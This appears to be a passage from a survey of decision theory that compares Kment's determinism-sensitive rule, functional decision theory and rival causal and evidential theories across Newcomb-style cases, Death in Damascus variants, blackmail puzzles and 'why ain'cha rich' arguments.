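Schwarz and many causal theorists find Ahmed's other case harder. Let L be the proposition that certain deterministic regularities are laws of nature. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Adam Elga, 2022) uses a deterministic version of Newtonian mechanics as its example. You are highly confident that L is true, you must either affirm or deny it, and you care only about telling the truth. It seems obvious that you should affirm L.

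Causal theory appears to agree if you treat L and its negation as the states. But many causal theorists use counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if you did something, to work out what an act would bring about. If the past and the laws determine that you affirm L, they can't both stay the same if you deny it. On David Lewis's standard account, the past stays the same until shortly before the act, and then a small violation of the actual laws, which Lewis called a miracle, allows you to act differently.

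Suppose L is true and you affirm it. If you had denied it, there would have been a miracle, so L would have been false and your denial true. Whenever affirming L would be true, then, denying it would be true too. Denying L therefore scores at least as high as affirming it, however confident you are in L. As Williamson and Sandgren (2021) put it in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, on causal theory you should deny Newtonian physics however sure of it you are.

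Other philosophers, including Cian Dorr, keep the laws fixed and let the past differ slightly instead. Kment grants that this view handles both of Ahmed's cases, but he changes the bet on the past to produce a case that it doesn't handle. The new P is the proposition that the state the universe was actually in yesterday, combined with whatever the laws are, necessitates that you don't raise your arm. If the laws would have been the same whatever you did, then whether P is true doesn't depend on what you do either, and the causal theory again recommends the losing bet.

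In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz identifies the underlying difficulty. You can't control the past or the laws of nature, but together they may entail what you do, and you can control what you do. If they do entail it, you can't hold fixed everything outside your control and still ask what would happen if you acted differently.

### The rule

Causal theorists often say that you should choose the act with the best expected effects. Kment argues that this gives causation the wrong role. Suppose you and Mary each have a button that will improve the world tomorrow. Only the first press counts, and Mary is certain to press hers tonight, after your chance has passed. If you press yours, you will cause the improvement. But the world will improve whether or not you press, so if you don't care who causes it, you have no reason to press.

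Kment thinks that causation determines which facts you should take for granted. A fact is *unaffected* if it is distinct from the acts you are choosing between and no chain of causes leads to it from your forming, or not forming, an intention to do one of them. Unless causes can work backwards in time, the unaffected facts include the whole past and the laws of nature. They also include future facts that don't depend on you, such as the result of a lottery you didn't enter. Under his principle of *Fixity*, if you are certain that something is an unaffected fact, you should remain certain of it when you suppose that you do any of the acts.

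You then evaluate an act A in four steps:

1. List every complete way the unaffected facts might be, as far as you know. Kment calls these background states.
2. Discard the background states that rule A out, and scale up your credences in the others so that they add up to 1.
3. For each remaining background state, find the utility of the outcome that A would have there.
4. Average these utilities, using the scaled-up credences as weights.

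If the Bᵢ are the background states, the score is

U(A) = Σ Pr(Bᵢ | A is possible) × U(Bᵢ & A)

where "A is possible" means that the unaffected facts don't rule A out. You should choose an act with the highest score.

Supposing that A is possible is different from supposing that you do it. If you are certain that the unaffected facts leave every act possible, you learn nothing from supposing that A is possible, and the rule gives the same scores as causal theory. If you are certain that those facts settle whether you do A, then A is possible only if you do it, and the rule gives A its evidential score. If you are unsure, A's score is a weighted average of its evidential score, calculated on the assumption that the facts settle whether you do it, and its causal score, calculated on the assumption that they don't. The weight on each score is your credence in the corresponding assumption, given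 that A is possible.

The second step needs a defence. Kment imagines an adviser who shares your values and knows all the unaffected facts. If those facts leave an act open, the adviser can tell you what it would achieve. But if they rule the act out, no possible world contains both the act and those facts, so the adviser can't give the act a value. Pruss encountered the same problem in *Causal Decision Theory and Determinism* (2010) when he proposed comparing the utilities that acts have given the fixed facts, since determinism can leave such a utility undefined. Kment handles such cases by estimating the act's value on the assumption that it has one.

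In *Causal Decision Theory* (2013), Ahmed claims that causal theory can escape his bet on the laws only in a way that entails incompatibilism, the view that you can't act freely if determinism is true. Kment takes no position on that. His reason for assuming that the act is possible is that it would otherwise have no value to estimate, not that you would otherwise be unfree.

### What the rule recommends

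In the bet on the past, raising your arm is possible only if P is false, so it scores −1. Keeping it down is possible only if P is true, so it scores 1. Kment's rule therefore recommends keeping your arm down, as evidential theory does.

In the bet on the laws, the rule recommends affirming L if your confidence in L is the same whichever act you assume to be possible. Otherwise it may not. Kment gives an example in which you are 70% confident of L:

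| Hypothesis | Credence | Can you affirm L? | Can you deny L? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true, and the past and the laws make you deny it | 0.6 | No | Yes |
| L is true, and the past and the laws make you affirm it | 0.1 | Yes | No |
| L is false, and you have a 1/7 chance of affirming it | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |

The hypotheses on which you can affirm L have a total credence of 0.4, and those on which L is also true have a credence of 0.1, so affirming scores 1/4. The hypotheses on which you can deny L have a total credence of 0.9, and those on which L is also false have a credence of 0.3, so denying scores 1/3 and you should deny L. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but it is hard to accept. Your choice gives you no evidence about L, and among people in your position, those who affirm L tell the truth 70% of the time, compared with 30% for those who deny it.

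In Newcomb's problem, Kment's advice depends on whether you think the unaffected facts settle your choice. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and you think the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. If you are certain that those facts do not settle your choice, taking one box scores $500,000 and taking both scores $501,000. If you are certain that they do, the options get their evidential scores, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, so you should take one box.

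Kment says that if you are unsure whether the facts settle your choice, the answer depends on the details of your credences. Suppose you also think that you are equally likely to take one box or both, and that whether the facts settle your choice has no bearing on what you will choose or how reliable the predictor is. The rule then recommends one box once your credence that they settle it passes about 0.2%. At 1%, one box scores about $502,500 and two boxes about $498,500. Few people can be 99.8% certain that nothing settles their choices, so in practice the theory recommends two-boxing to very few.

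Death in Damascus, which Kment doesn't discuss, produces almost the opposite problem. If the traveller who would rather die in Aleppo is certain that the unaffected facts settle where she goes, Kment's rule agrees with evidential theory and recommends staying. If she is certain that they don't, it agrees with causal theory and recommends going to Damascus once she is more than 55% sure that she will stay. If she is 60% sure of staying, she needs to be about 83% confident that the facts settle her choice before the rule recommends staying. (This again assumes that settled choices are no more likely to go one way than the other.) Barnett's, Podgorski's and Gallow's theories recommend both staying in Aleppo and taking two boxes, whatever you believe about determinism.

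The other objection is that the theory's advice changes too suddenly. Suppose you are certain that the facts give either one-boxing or two-boxing a 99.99% chance but don't settle which you will do. Under Kment's rule, two-boxing is then better by $1,000. If you instead become certain that the facts do settle it, one-boxing is better by $979,000. Teddy Seidenfeld and Ahmed raised worries of this kind about infallible predictors. Kment replies that the credences you should use also change suddenly. While both acts are open, assuming that one-boxing is possible leaves your credence in a full box at 0.5. Once the facts settle your choice, the same assumption raises it to 0.99. This explains the jump, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that you should assume the act is possible.

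Kment must also restrict the argument from dominance, since it recommends raising your arm in the bet on the past and taking both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem. He accepts the argument only when your credence in each state stays the same whichever act you assume to be possible.

### News from the future

In *Decision and foreknowledge* (2022), Gallow defends the causal theory against cases in which an oracle tells you about the consequences of your choice. The oracle has foreknowledge in a strict sense, because the future events themselves cause its knowledge. Lewis thought such cases were much more problematic than Newcomb's problem, but Gallow argues that they raise no new problem for the causal theory.

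In one of Gallow's examples, Santa has left one gift for you and one for your sister. One contains this year's hottest toy and the other coal. You may put a sticker on either, and the oracle says that the gift you put it on will be the one with the toy. Gallow thinks you have no more reason to put the sticker on your own gift than on your sister's, tempting as that may be, because the sticker doesn't change what Santa packed. He suggests imagining a friend who can see inside both gifts. Whatever the friend sees, they would think you were wasting your money if you paid $90 to put the sticker on your own.

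Kment's rule gives the same verdict if you are certain that the unaffected facts leave your choice open. The contents of the gifts are among the unaffected facts, but the oracle's announcement is not, because your choice helps to cause it. But if you are certain that those facts settle your choice, the rule follows evidential theory and recommends putting the sticker on your own gift.

In another case, you can pay $50 for a bet that returns $150 if a fair coin lands heads, but the oracle says it will land tails. If you suppose that the coin would still have an even chance of landing heads if you bet, you should expect to gain $25. Gallow replies that betting doesn't affect how the coin lands, so you should hold the result fixed and expect to lose $50. He cites Kment's earlier work as one source for this principle, which also agrees with Fixity.

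Gallow admits that causal theory has trouble with some decisions involving foreknowledge, but says the trouble is old. Suppose you must flip one of two coins. The black coin has a 2/3 chance of heads, and if you flip it, you win $90 on heads and lose $90 on tails. The white coin has a 2/3 chance of tails and involves no bet. The oracle says that the coin you flip will land tails. If c is your act credence in flipping the black coin, flipping it scores 30 − 120c and flipping the white coin scores 0. Causal theory therefore recommends black if c is below 25% and white if it is above, just as its advice in Death in Damascus depends on what you expect to do. The pairwise rule also applies here, and since you fall short by 90 if you flip black and by 30 if you flip white, white wins by 60.

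Gallow and Kment both imagine an adviser who knows more than you do, but disagree about what the adviser can tell you. Gallow's friend can say that going to Damascus would save you even when she knows you will go to Aleppo, whereas Kment's adviser can't evaluate an act ruled out by facts your decision doesn't affect. Gallow doesn't apply his test to Ahmed's bet on the past, but a friend who knew whether P was true would presumably say that raising your arm pays $9 more. Kment would object that the friend is comparing what you will do with an act that the past and the laws of nature make impossible.

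### Causation, counterfactuals and rival repairs

Kment's rule requires a notion of causation on which your decision does not affect the past or the laws, even if determinism is true. That notion must distinguish between statements that are true in exactly the same possible worlds. Under determinism, the laws and yesterday's complete state together entail tomorrow's complete state, and the laws and tomorrow's state together entail yesterday's. A statement of the laws and yesterday's state is therefore true in exactly the same possible worlds as a statement of the laws and tomorrow's state, but only the first is sure to be unaffected by your decision.

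The rule doesn't use counterfactuals, but Kment explains them in terms of causation. Suppose you declined lottery ticket 17, and it won. You would have won if you had bought it, because your refusal had no influence on the draw. But if the company had used a different machine, ticket 17 might not have won, because the choice of machine helped to cause the result. If we accept this explanation, defining causation in terms of counterfactuals would be circular. Kment also assumes that an act and the unaffected facts together always fix an outcome, so his rule doesn't yet cover Gallow's black coin, although he expects it to be fairly easy to extend.

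Sandgren and Williamson (2020) propose a smaller repair, Selective Causal Decision Theory, which ignores an outcome of an act if you are certain that the act could lead to it only by violating the laws of nature. On this theory, you should keep your arm down in the bet on the past. Sandgren and Williamson hope that it can also recommend taking two boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem, but Solomon doubts this in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*.

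Kment objects to their theory with another bet. Yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 60% chance of tails. Raising your arm wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and not raising it wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Both acts can now lead to winning or losing without violating any laws, so the selective theory ignores none of these possibilities and recommends raising your arm. But if you raise it, P is false, and you win only if the coin landed heads. Kment's rule therefore scores raising your arm at 0.4 and not raising it at 0.6.

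Joyce holds that you have no real choice if the past and the laws settle what you do, so you should deliberate on the assumption that they don't. Kment replies with a bet on determinism. Betting on determinism wins you $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses you $1,000,000 if it is true and wins you $1 if it is false. Joyce's reasoning seems to favour betting against determinism even if you are very confident that it is true. McNamara keeps the causal theory's focus on effects and attributes the theory's mistakes to ignoring how the meaning of counterfactuals changes with context.

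Elga argues that no rule for supposing that you act differently can lead you both to affirm L in the bet on the laws and to take both boxes in a Newcomb problem whose payoffs depend on the same laws. Fusco replies by treating the laws as predictors and rejecting one of Elga's assumptions about the probabilities that a causal theorist must use in the two decisions. Kment avoids the dilemma by giving up two-boxing when you are certain that the past and the laws settle your choice.

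## Functional decision theory: choosing the output of a decision procedure

Kment's advice about Newcomb's problem depends on how far you think the past and the laws of nature settle your choice. Functional decision theory recommends taking one box whatever you think about that, as long as the predictor's guess depends on how you make decisions. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) treats a decision as the output of a procedure, a fixed function that takes in your beliefs, aims and observations and returns an act. A good predictor has already run that procedure or a close model of it. On this theory, you should therefore choose the output that would have the best results, including its effect on the prediction.

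"Functional Decision Theory: A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality" compares you and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither causes the other's answer. In the paper's opening example, you play a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin in another room. You each get $1,000,000 if you both cooperate and $1,000 if you both defect. If only one of you defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Defecting causally dominates cooperating, because it gets you $1,000 more whatever your twin does. But a functional decision theorist cooperates, because her twin's reasoning will reach the same conclusion as hers, and $1,000,000 is better than $1,000.

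The theory has two forerunners, which developed mostly outside philosophy journals. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory on the forum Less Wrong in 2009. Under it, you follow the plan for responding to observations that looked best before you observed anything. In 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky set out timeless decision theory, in which you choose as if you were fixing the output of the computation behind your act. *[Error]: Statistical Death in Damascus*, a forum post whose author later withdrew its main calculation, calls functional theory the most recent development of both. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2017) presents functional theory as the institute's proposal for a general-purpose decision theory.

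### The variable you change

Let F be the output of your decision procedure. The functional expected utility of an act X is

FEU(X) = Σ Pr(Sᵢ | do(F = X)) × U(Sᵢ & X)

The *do* notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. You start with a diagram of which variables depend on which, set F to X, recalculate everything that depends on F, and leave everything else alone. In the same notation, causal expected utility is

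CEU(X) = Σ Pr(Sᵢ | do(Act = X)) × U(Sᵢ & X)

Your act doesn't influence the state, so the probability in the causal formula is your present credence in Sᵢ. Causal and functional decision theory differ only in the variable they change. Causal decision theory changes the act alone, which leaves yesterday's prediction as it was. Functional decision theory changes the output of the procedure, and the act and the prediction both change because they depend on it.

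With the 99% predictor, Newcomb's problem comes out as follows, where p is your present credence that the opaque box is full:

| Theory | What you suppose | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Your act changes and the prediction doesn't | $1,000,000p | $1,000,000p + $1,000 |
| Functional | The output changes, and the act and prediction change with it | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Evidential | You learn which act you choose | $990,000 | $11,000 |

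The functional and evidential scores are the same here, but for different reasons. In the medical version, a gene causes both the taste for smoking and the disease. Functional theory permits smoking in this case without a tickle defence, because the gene doesn't model your reasoning and would be the same if your procedure gave a different output.

Functional decision theory rejects taking both boxes, the verdict that Wedgwood, Podgorski and Gallow all try to save. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the argument from dominance supports taking both boxes, because it varies your act while holding the prediction fixed. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 when the sum is still 7336. If you let the prediction change along with your output, taking both boxes makes you worse off. A two-boxer will reply that the prediction has already been made, so this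 argument alone won't persuade her.

### Paying to flee from Death

Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, look for support for functional decision theory in cases where more people agree about what to do. In their version of the Damascus story, you start in Damascus, survival is worth 1000, fleeing to Aleppo lowers your payoff by 1, and Death always predicts correctly where you will be.

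| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 999 | −1 |

If your decision procedure outputs "stay", Death is in Damascus and you get 0; if it outputs "flee", Death is in Aleppo and you get −1. Functional theory therefore recommends staying and saving your money. Under Joyce's version of causal theory, deliberation ends when your credence in staying is 0.5005, and you may then do either. As *Cheating Death in Damascus* points out, you may pay to flee even though you know you will die wherever you go.

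This is a problem for the causal theory, but it doesn't favour functional theory over the other repairs. Evidential theory also gives scores of 0 and −1, and the pairwise margin favours staying by 2.

Without the merchant's coin, going to either city is worth 0 on functional theory. With a fee of f, buying the coin is worth 500 − f, so you should buy it at any fee below 500. Evidential theory gives the same limit, while tournament theory's limit is half that. Functional theory also recommends buying the coin at a fee of 1 if Death always waits in Aleppo when he foresees the purchase. In that case, Gallow's theory recommends going to Damascus, where you die.

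The theories disagree most clearly in a case that Levinstein and Soares call Death on Olympus. You can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay 1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Surviving is worth 1,000, as before. If you die on Olympus, you get to talk with the gods, which is worth 1,501 to you.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1000 | 1000 |
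| Stay in Damascus | 1000 | 0 | 1000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Functional and evidential theory both recommend climbing Olympus, which gets you 500, while either city gets you nothing. But both cities causally dominate Olympus, so the causal theory never recommends the climb. In pairwise comparisons, each city beats Olympus by 0 + 1 + 1000 − 500 = 501 and the two cities tie, so tournament theory and Gallow's theory permit both cities and forbid the climb. Nearly all of that margin comes from supposing that you climb, since Death would then be on Olympus and either city would have been worth 500 more.

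Levinstein and Soares think climbing is obviously right. A two-boxer has a reason to disagree, because climbing, like taking one box, does better on average even though another act is better in every state. Still, the pairwise theories don't recommend climbing, so they won't satisfy someone who finds it compelling.

### A letter about termites

XOR Blackmail shows that functional theory differs from evidential theory. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor who never errs knows whether the rumour is true. She sends you a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of these is true: the house is sound and you will pay on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and you will not pay. You receive the letter.

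According to evidential theory, you should pay, because paying means the house is sound and you lose $1,000, while refusing means it has termites and you lose $1,000,000. The tickle defence doesn't help, since someone who already knows she will pay still has the same reason to pay.

On functional theory, your output affects when the letter arrives but not whether you have termites. Suppose there was a 10% chance of termites before any letter came:

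- **Pay:** the letter arrives only when the house is sound. You lose $1,000,000 with probability 0.1 and $1,000 with probability 0.9, or $100,900 on average.
- **Refuse:** the letter arrives only when the house has termites. You lose $1,000,000 with probability 0.1, or $100,000 on average.

So you should refuse. (The formula in *Cheating Death in Damascus* subtracts the $1,000 whether or not the letter comes, which makes the loss from paying $101,000.) Causal theory agrees, because paying doesn't remove termites, and the pairwise margin for refusing is $2,000. Even an evidential theorist would want to commit to refusing before any letter arrived. She pays only because, once the letter has arrived, paying is evidence that she has no termites.

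### Acting against what you can see

The functional calculation deliberately averages over cases in which no letter arrives, even though you are holding the letter. In functional theory, you choose your procedure's output for an observation and count how that output affects whether you would make the observation at all, so you don't discard the possibilities that the observation rules out.

The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts in the million only if she predicts that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. When you can see the million, causal and evidential theory both recommend taking both boxes, because that gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. For functional theory, Yudkowsky and Soares compare two procedures that differ only in what they do when both boxes are full. With a 99% accurate predictor, the procedure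 that takes one box in that case averages $990,010, and the one that takes both averages $11,000. Functional theory therefore recommends leaving the $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend this by comparing it with Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem. You are dying in the desert, and a driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy will take you to town only if you will pay her $1,000 when you arrive. Once you are in town, you gain nothing by paying. Many people still think you should pay, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two problems have the same structure. They admit that gratitude to the driver may influence this intuition, which weakens the comparison as an argument about self-interest.

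Functional decision theory's advice about blackmail is harder to accept. In one example, a program will publish a secret that costs you $1,000,000 unless you pay $1,000. The blackmailer starts the program only if she predicts that you will pay, but 0.09% of the time she wrongly predicts payment from someone who would refuse. A policy of refusing therefore costs $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for a policy of paying. The theory tells you to refuse even when the program is already running and refusing will certainly cost you $1,000,000. It recommends paying only if the error rate is above 0.1%.

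Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls this kind of advice insane. In his version, paying $1 would save you from ruin, and you know you will never be blackmailed again. Under functional decision theory you should still refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies, "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He concedes that neither side can prove the other wrong from neutral premises.

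William MacAskill made the objection more vivid in a critique he posted on Less Wrong in 2019. You must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100 and the left-hand box is free, but you can see a bomb in the left-hand box that will burn you to death if you take that box. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right-hand box. If she had predicted that you would take the left-hand box, she would have kept it empty. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and you are the last person in the universe, so nobody else can learn from your choice.

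According to functional decision theory, you should take the left-hand box. If your decision procedure takes that box, the box will almost never contain a bomb, whereas taking the right-hand box always costs $100. The left-hand box is therefore better unless you value your life at more than 10²⁶ dollars.

A defender can say that the procedure saves $100 for almost everyone who follows it, and that MacAskill describes an extremely rare exception. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this kind of loss in the blackmail case. The likely saving is an understandable reason to want such a procedure before the predictor examines you. But the person looking at the bomb is already one of the exceptions and cannot end up among the majority.

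Another reply is that the person facing the blackmailer can't be sure she is real. According to a comment under Schwarz's post, a defender writing as dxu argued that she might be only a hypothetical version of the real person, and that her choice determines which she is. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. The defender's argument is stronger if the predictor runs a conscious simulation that can't tell itself apart from the real person. But then defenders of causal theory can appeal to the same uncertainty, since a simulated choice causes what goes into the box, and a simulation that cares about the real person would take that into account.

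Schwarz also has a different explanation of why refusing blackmail can seem sensible. People with enough pride may prefer exposure to paying, and people who care about their twin's prison sentence will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Under causal theory, both acts are rational for people with those aims. This explains much of the appeal of functional theory's verdicts in ordinary life, but it doesn't justify one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

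### Supposing that a function gives another answer

Functional decision theory needs an account of what would be true if your decision procedure gave a different output. If a function returns "one box" for your beliefs, aims and observations, it does so as a matter of logic. Supposing that it returns "two boxes" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory is that it lacks a satisfactory account of such suppositions. Their formula takes the diagram of dependencies as given, and they say that working one out from evidence may be the largest open problem in the theory.

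Schwarz explains why the gap matters. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If functional decision theory did the same, supposing that your procedure took both boxes would imply that the opaque box was empty and also contained a million dollars, so you could never compare two acts. He adds that your credences would become incoherent, since you would remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out.

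Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. They also think that you need only a narrow supposition about how a particular predictor would respond. These are grounds for hope, but the twin prime example is easier because nobody knows whether the conjecture is true. A functional decision theorist may be almost certain that her procedure takes one box and must still suppose that it doesn't.

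They also argue that causal theory is no better off if determinism is true, because a deterministic agent can perform only one act and must still imagine performing others. Schwarz denies that causal theory requires any logically impossible supposition. When you imagine taking one box, you can also imagine that your decision procedure outputs one box. He asks why functional theory doesn't have you suppose only the contingent claim that you are the kind of agent who would choose a given act in this problem.

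The advice also depends on which decisions the supposition covers. In a case Schwarz calls Procreation, you know that having children would make your life miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed functional theory. If the theory recommended not having children, you might well not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. So the theory recommends having children, which will make you miserable, even though you already exist.

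A commenter named artifax objected that the story is inconsistent if every generation must make the same choice for the same reason, because someone at the start of the chain would have had no such reason. Schwarz answered that he meant the link between father and child to be only probable. The story is then consistent, and he sees no sense in which followers of functional decision theory do better in it, even on average.

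### When a prediction depends on you

The diagram must also show which other systems run your procedure. A predictor's model of you will rarely be an exact copy, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes that there is no full theory of similarity between procedures. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which procedure a system runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. Whether it performs the same calculation seems to depend on what its users take the sign to mean. If there is no fact about which procedure a physical system runs, functional theory has no definite recommendation.

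Levinstein and Soares leave that theory to later work and say that the right diagram is clear in the cases they discuss. But they judge two of their examples differently. They say that Death's location depends on your procedure even if he merely looks up your destination in a reliable appointment book. If a predictor knows that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and judges you by your eye color alone, they say that her prediction doesn't depend on your procedure and that you should take both boxes. Her predictions could be very reliable too, so reliability can't be enough for dependence.

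How much this matters depends on the predictor. Let c be your credence that her prediction depends on your output, and suppose that otherwise your choice makes no difference to it. With the usual boxes and a 99% accurate predictor, functional theory recommends taking one box if 980,000c is more than 1,000, which means c must be above about 0.1%. In Gallow's television game show, where the software is 51% accurate, the theory recommends leaving the guaranteed $10,000 behind only if 20,000c is more than 10,000. You would need to be more than 50% confident that the software responds to how you decide and not just to your age or where you live. It isn't clear what evidence would settle that.

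### Choosing a theory, a policy or an act

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, studies a similar question without impossible suppositions. He represents Newcomb's problem as a set of equations in which a person's decision theory is a separate variable. That theory may influence both her act and the prediction, for example through brain activity that the predictor can measure. He compares this variable to the decision procedure in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. He asks how well people would do on average if a policy-maker could make everyone follow a given theory, rather than what one person should do.

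Let x be the small prize, z the large one, and Δ the amount by which the probability of a two-box prediction rises if everyone follows causal instead of evidential theory. Sjölander assumes that people model their situation correctly and that the predictor is good enough for evidential theory to recommend one box. Causal theory then does better on average exactly when

Δ < x/z

With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.001. If the predictor relies only on age, sex and education, Δ is zero and followers of causal theory end up $1,000 richer than followers of evidential theory. If the theory a person follows completely determines the prediction, Δ is 1 and followers of evidential theory get $1,000,000 while followers of causal theory get $1,000.

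Sjölander doesn't rank functional theory, but his model helps to explain its purpose. Evidential theory responds to the correlation between acts and predictions, which can be strong even when Δ is zero. A functional decision theorist who judged the dependence correctly would take one box when Δ is above the threshold and both when it is below, and so match whichever of the other two theories does better. This is a reason to teach people functional theory if they can make that judgment. It doesn't give someone already facing the boxes a reason to take only one, because any effect her theory has on the prediction has already happened. A causal theorist can therefore agree that functional theory should be taught to such people and still take both boxes.

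A similar limit applies to a recent experiment in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a program that chooses between policies, which are rules for acting that may involve chance. An infra-Bayesian program can use a set of hypotheses without assigning a probability to each, and it picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward.

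In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. The predictor reads the program's policy and is right with probability α. Always taking one box earns 10α on average and always taking both earns 11 − 10α:

| Predictor's accuracy | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| 0.55 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
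| 0.90 | $9.00 | $2.00 |
| 1.00 | $10.00 | $1.00 |

Aryal and colleagues gave the program the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, it took both boxes when the accuracy was below 0.55 and one box when it was above. The program learned nothing in this test, and there were no unknowns for the worst-case rule to handle, so the result reflects the arithmetic in the table.

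They say that the program picks the best act for the correct reason, while evidential theory recommends the same act but gets the causal structure wrong. The test can't support that contrast, because evidential theory and functional theory both switch from two boxes to one at the same accuracy as the program. Even a causal theorist would choose the one-box policy above an accuracy of 0.55 if she could choose it before the predictor read it, since her choice would then cause the prediction. The program likewise selects a policy and passes it to the simulated environment before the predictor responds. The result therefore shows that a program can find the most profitable policy for a predictor to read, but leaves open whether someone should take one box after the predictor has filled the boxes.

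## Do these theories lose money?

One-boxers have long cited their winnings as evidence that they choose well. In Newcomb's problem, followers of evidential theory nearly always leave with $1,000,000 and followers of causal theory with $1,000. In 1981 David Lewis reported that one-boxers taunted two-boxers with the question "why ain'cha rich?" You can test the newer theories the same way, by working out what their followers should expect to earn.

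### Riches and opportunities

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), objects to the usual way of stating the argument. With a 90% reliable predictor, the expected return is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. But these expected returns are just evidential expected utilities, so a causal theorist has no reason to accept them as the measure of rationality. Wells thinks the argument is stronger as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers are richer on average, and the best explanation is supposedly that they choose rationally.

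Causal theorists also argue that one-boxers end up richer because they were offered more. In a case Wells calls Bluecomb, an observer puts the million in the opaque box if she judges that you have blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both, one-boxers will be much richer, although each of them left $1,000 behind for nothing. Wells thinks the same is true of Newcomb's problem, with some feature of your brain in place of eye colour. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which he serves a five-star menu to known causal theorists, while evidential theorists choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists eat better, but that doesn't support their theory.

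An evidential theorist can answer that these comparisons leave out what matters. If you know the colour of your eyes, evidential theory also recommends taking both boxes in Bluecomb, because your choice tells you nothing new about the opaque box. Ahmed connects the causalist reply to a debate about free will. In a Frankfurt case, someone acts on her own decision, but a bystander would have stepped in if she had been about to decide otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who uses the reply must say that people in such cases still have certain opportunities.

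The argument from wealth also favors a theory that evidential theorists reject. Suppose you may look inside the opaque box before choosing, or pay a fee to choose without looking. An evidential theorist knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees. With a 90% reliable predictor, she would pay up to $799,000 not to look. Someone who looks and still takes only the opaque box earns more than she does, because he pays no fee. Wells calls the theory that recommends this insane, though functional theory gives similar advice when both boxes are transparent. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, concludes that evidential theorists' wealth doesn't vindicate their theory, because their success doesn't generalize.

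### A case with a fair coin

Wells thinks that comparing earnings is legitimate when everyone has the same opportunities, and he designed a case in which causal theorists then come out ahead. A fair coin settles whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. After the coin has settled the contents, a predictor guesses whether you will pay and sets a light accordingly:

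| | Predicted that you take it free | Predicted that you pay |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | Light on | A second coin decides |
| Invoice in the box | A second coin decides | Light off |

You may look at the light before deciding, or you may pay $2,000 to decide without looking. If the predictor never errs, the evidential scores after you look are these, in dollars:

| | Light on | Light off |
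|---|---|---|
| Pay $3,000 for the box | 3,000 | −3,667 |
| Take it free | 2,667 | −4,000 |

If the light is on and you pay, the box must contain the cheque, because the light would have been off if the box held the invoice and you had been predicted to pay. If you take the box free instead, there is a one-third chance that it contains the invoice. If the light is off and you take the box free, it must contain the invoice, whereas if you pay, there is a one-third chance that it contains the cheque. So evidential theory recommends paying in both cases.

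Before she looks, however, an evidential theorist expects to lose $2,000 on average if she pays for the box and to gain $1,000 if she takes it free. She knows that looking would lead her to pay, so she spends $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box free, which leaves her $1,000 worse off on average. A causal theorist looks at the light, takes the box free and gains $1,000 on average.

The newer theories mostly do as well as causal theory here. Taking the box for free is $3,000 better whatever it contains, so it wins the pairwise comparison by 6,000. Wedgwood's theory also recommends taking it for free, as does functional theory, because the output of your decision procedure doesn't affect the contents. Kment's theory loses money, as evidential theory does, if you are certain that facts your decision doesn't affect settle what you will do.

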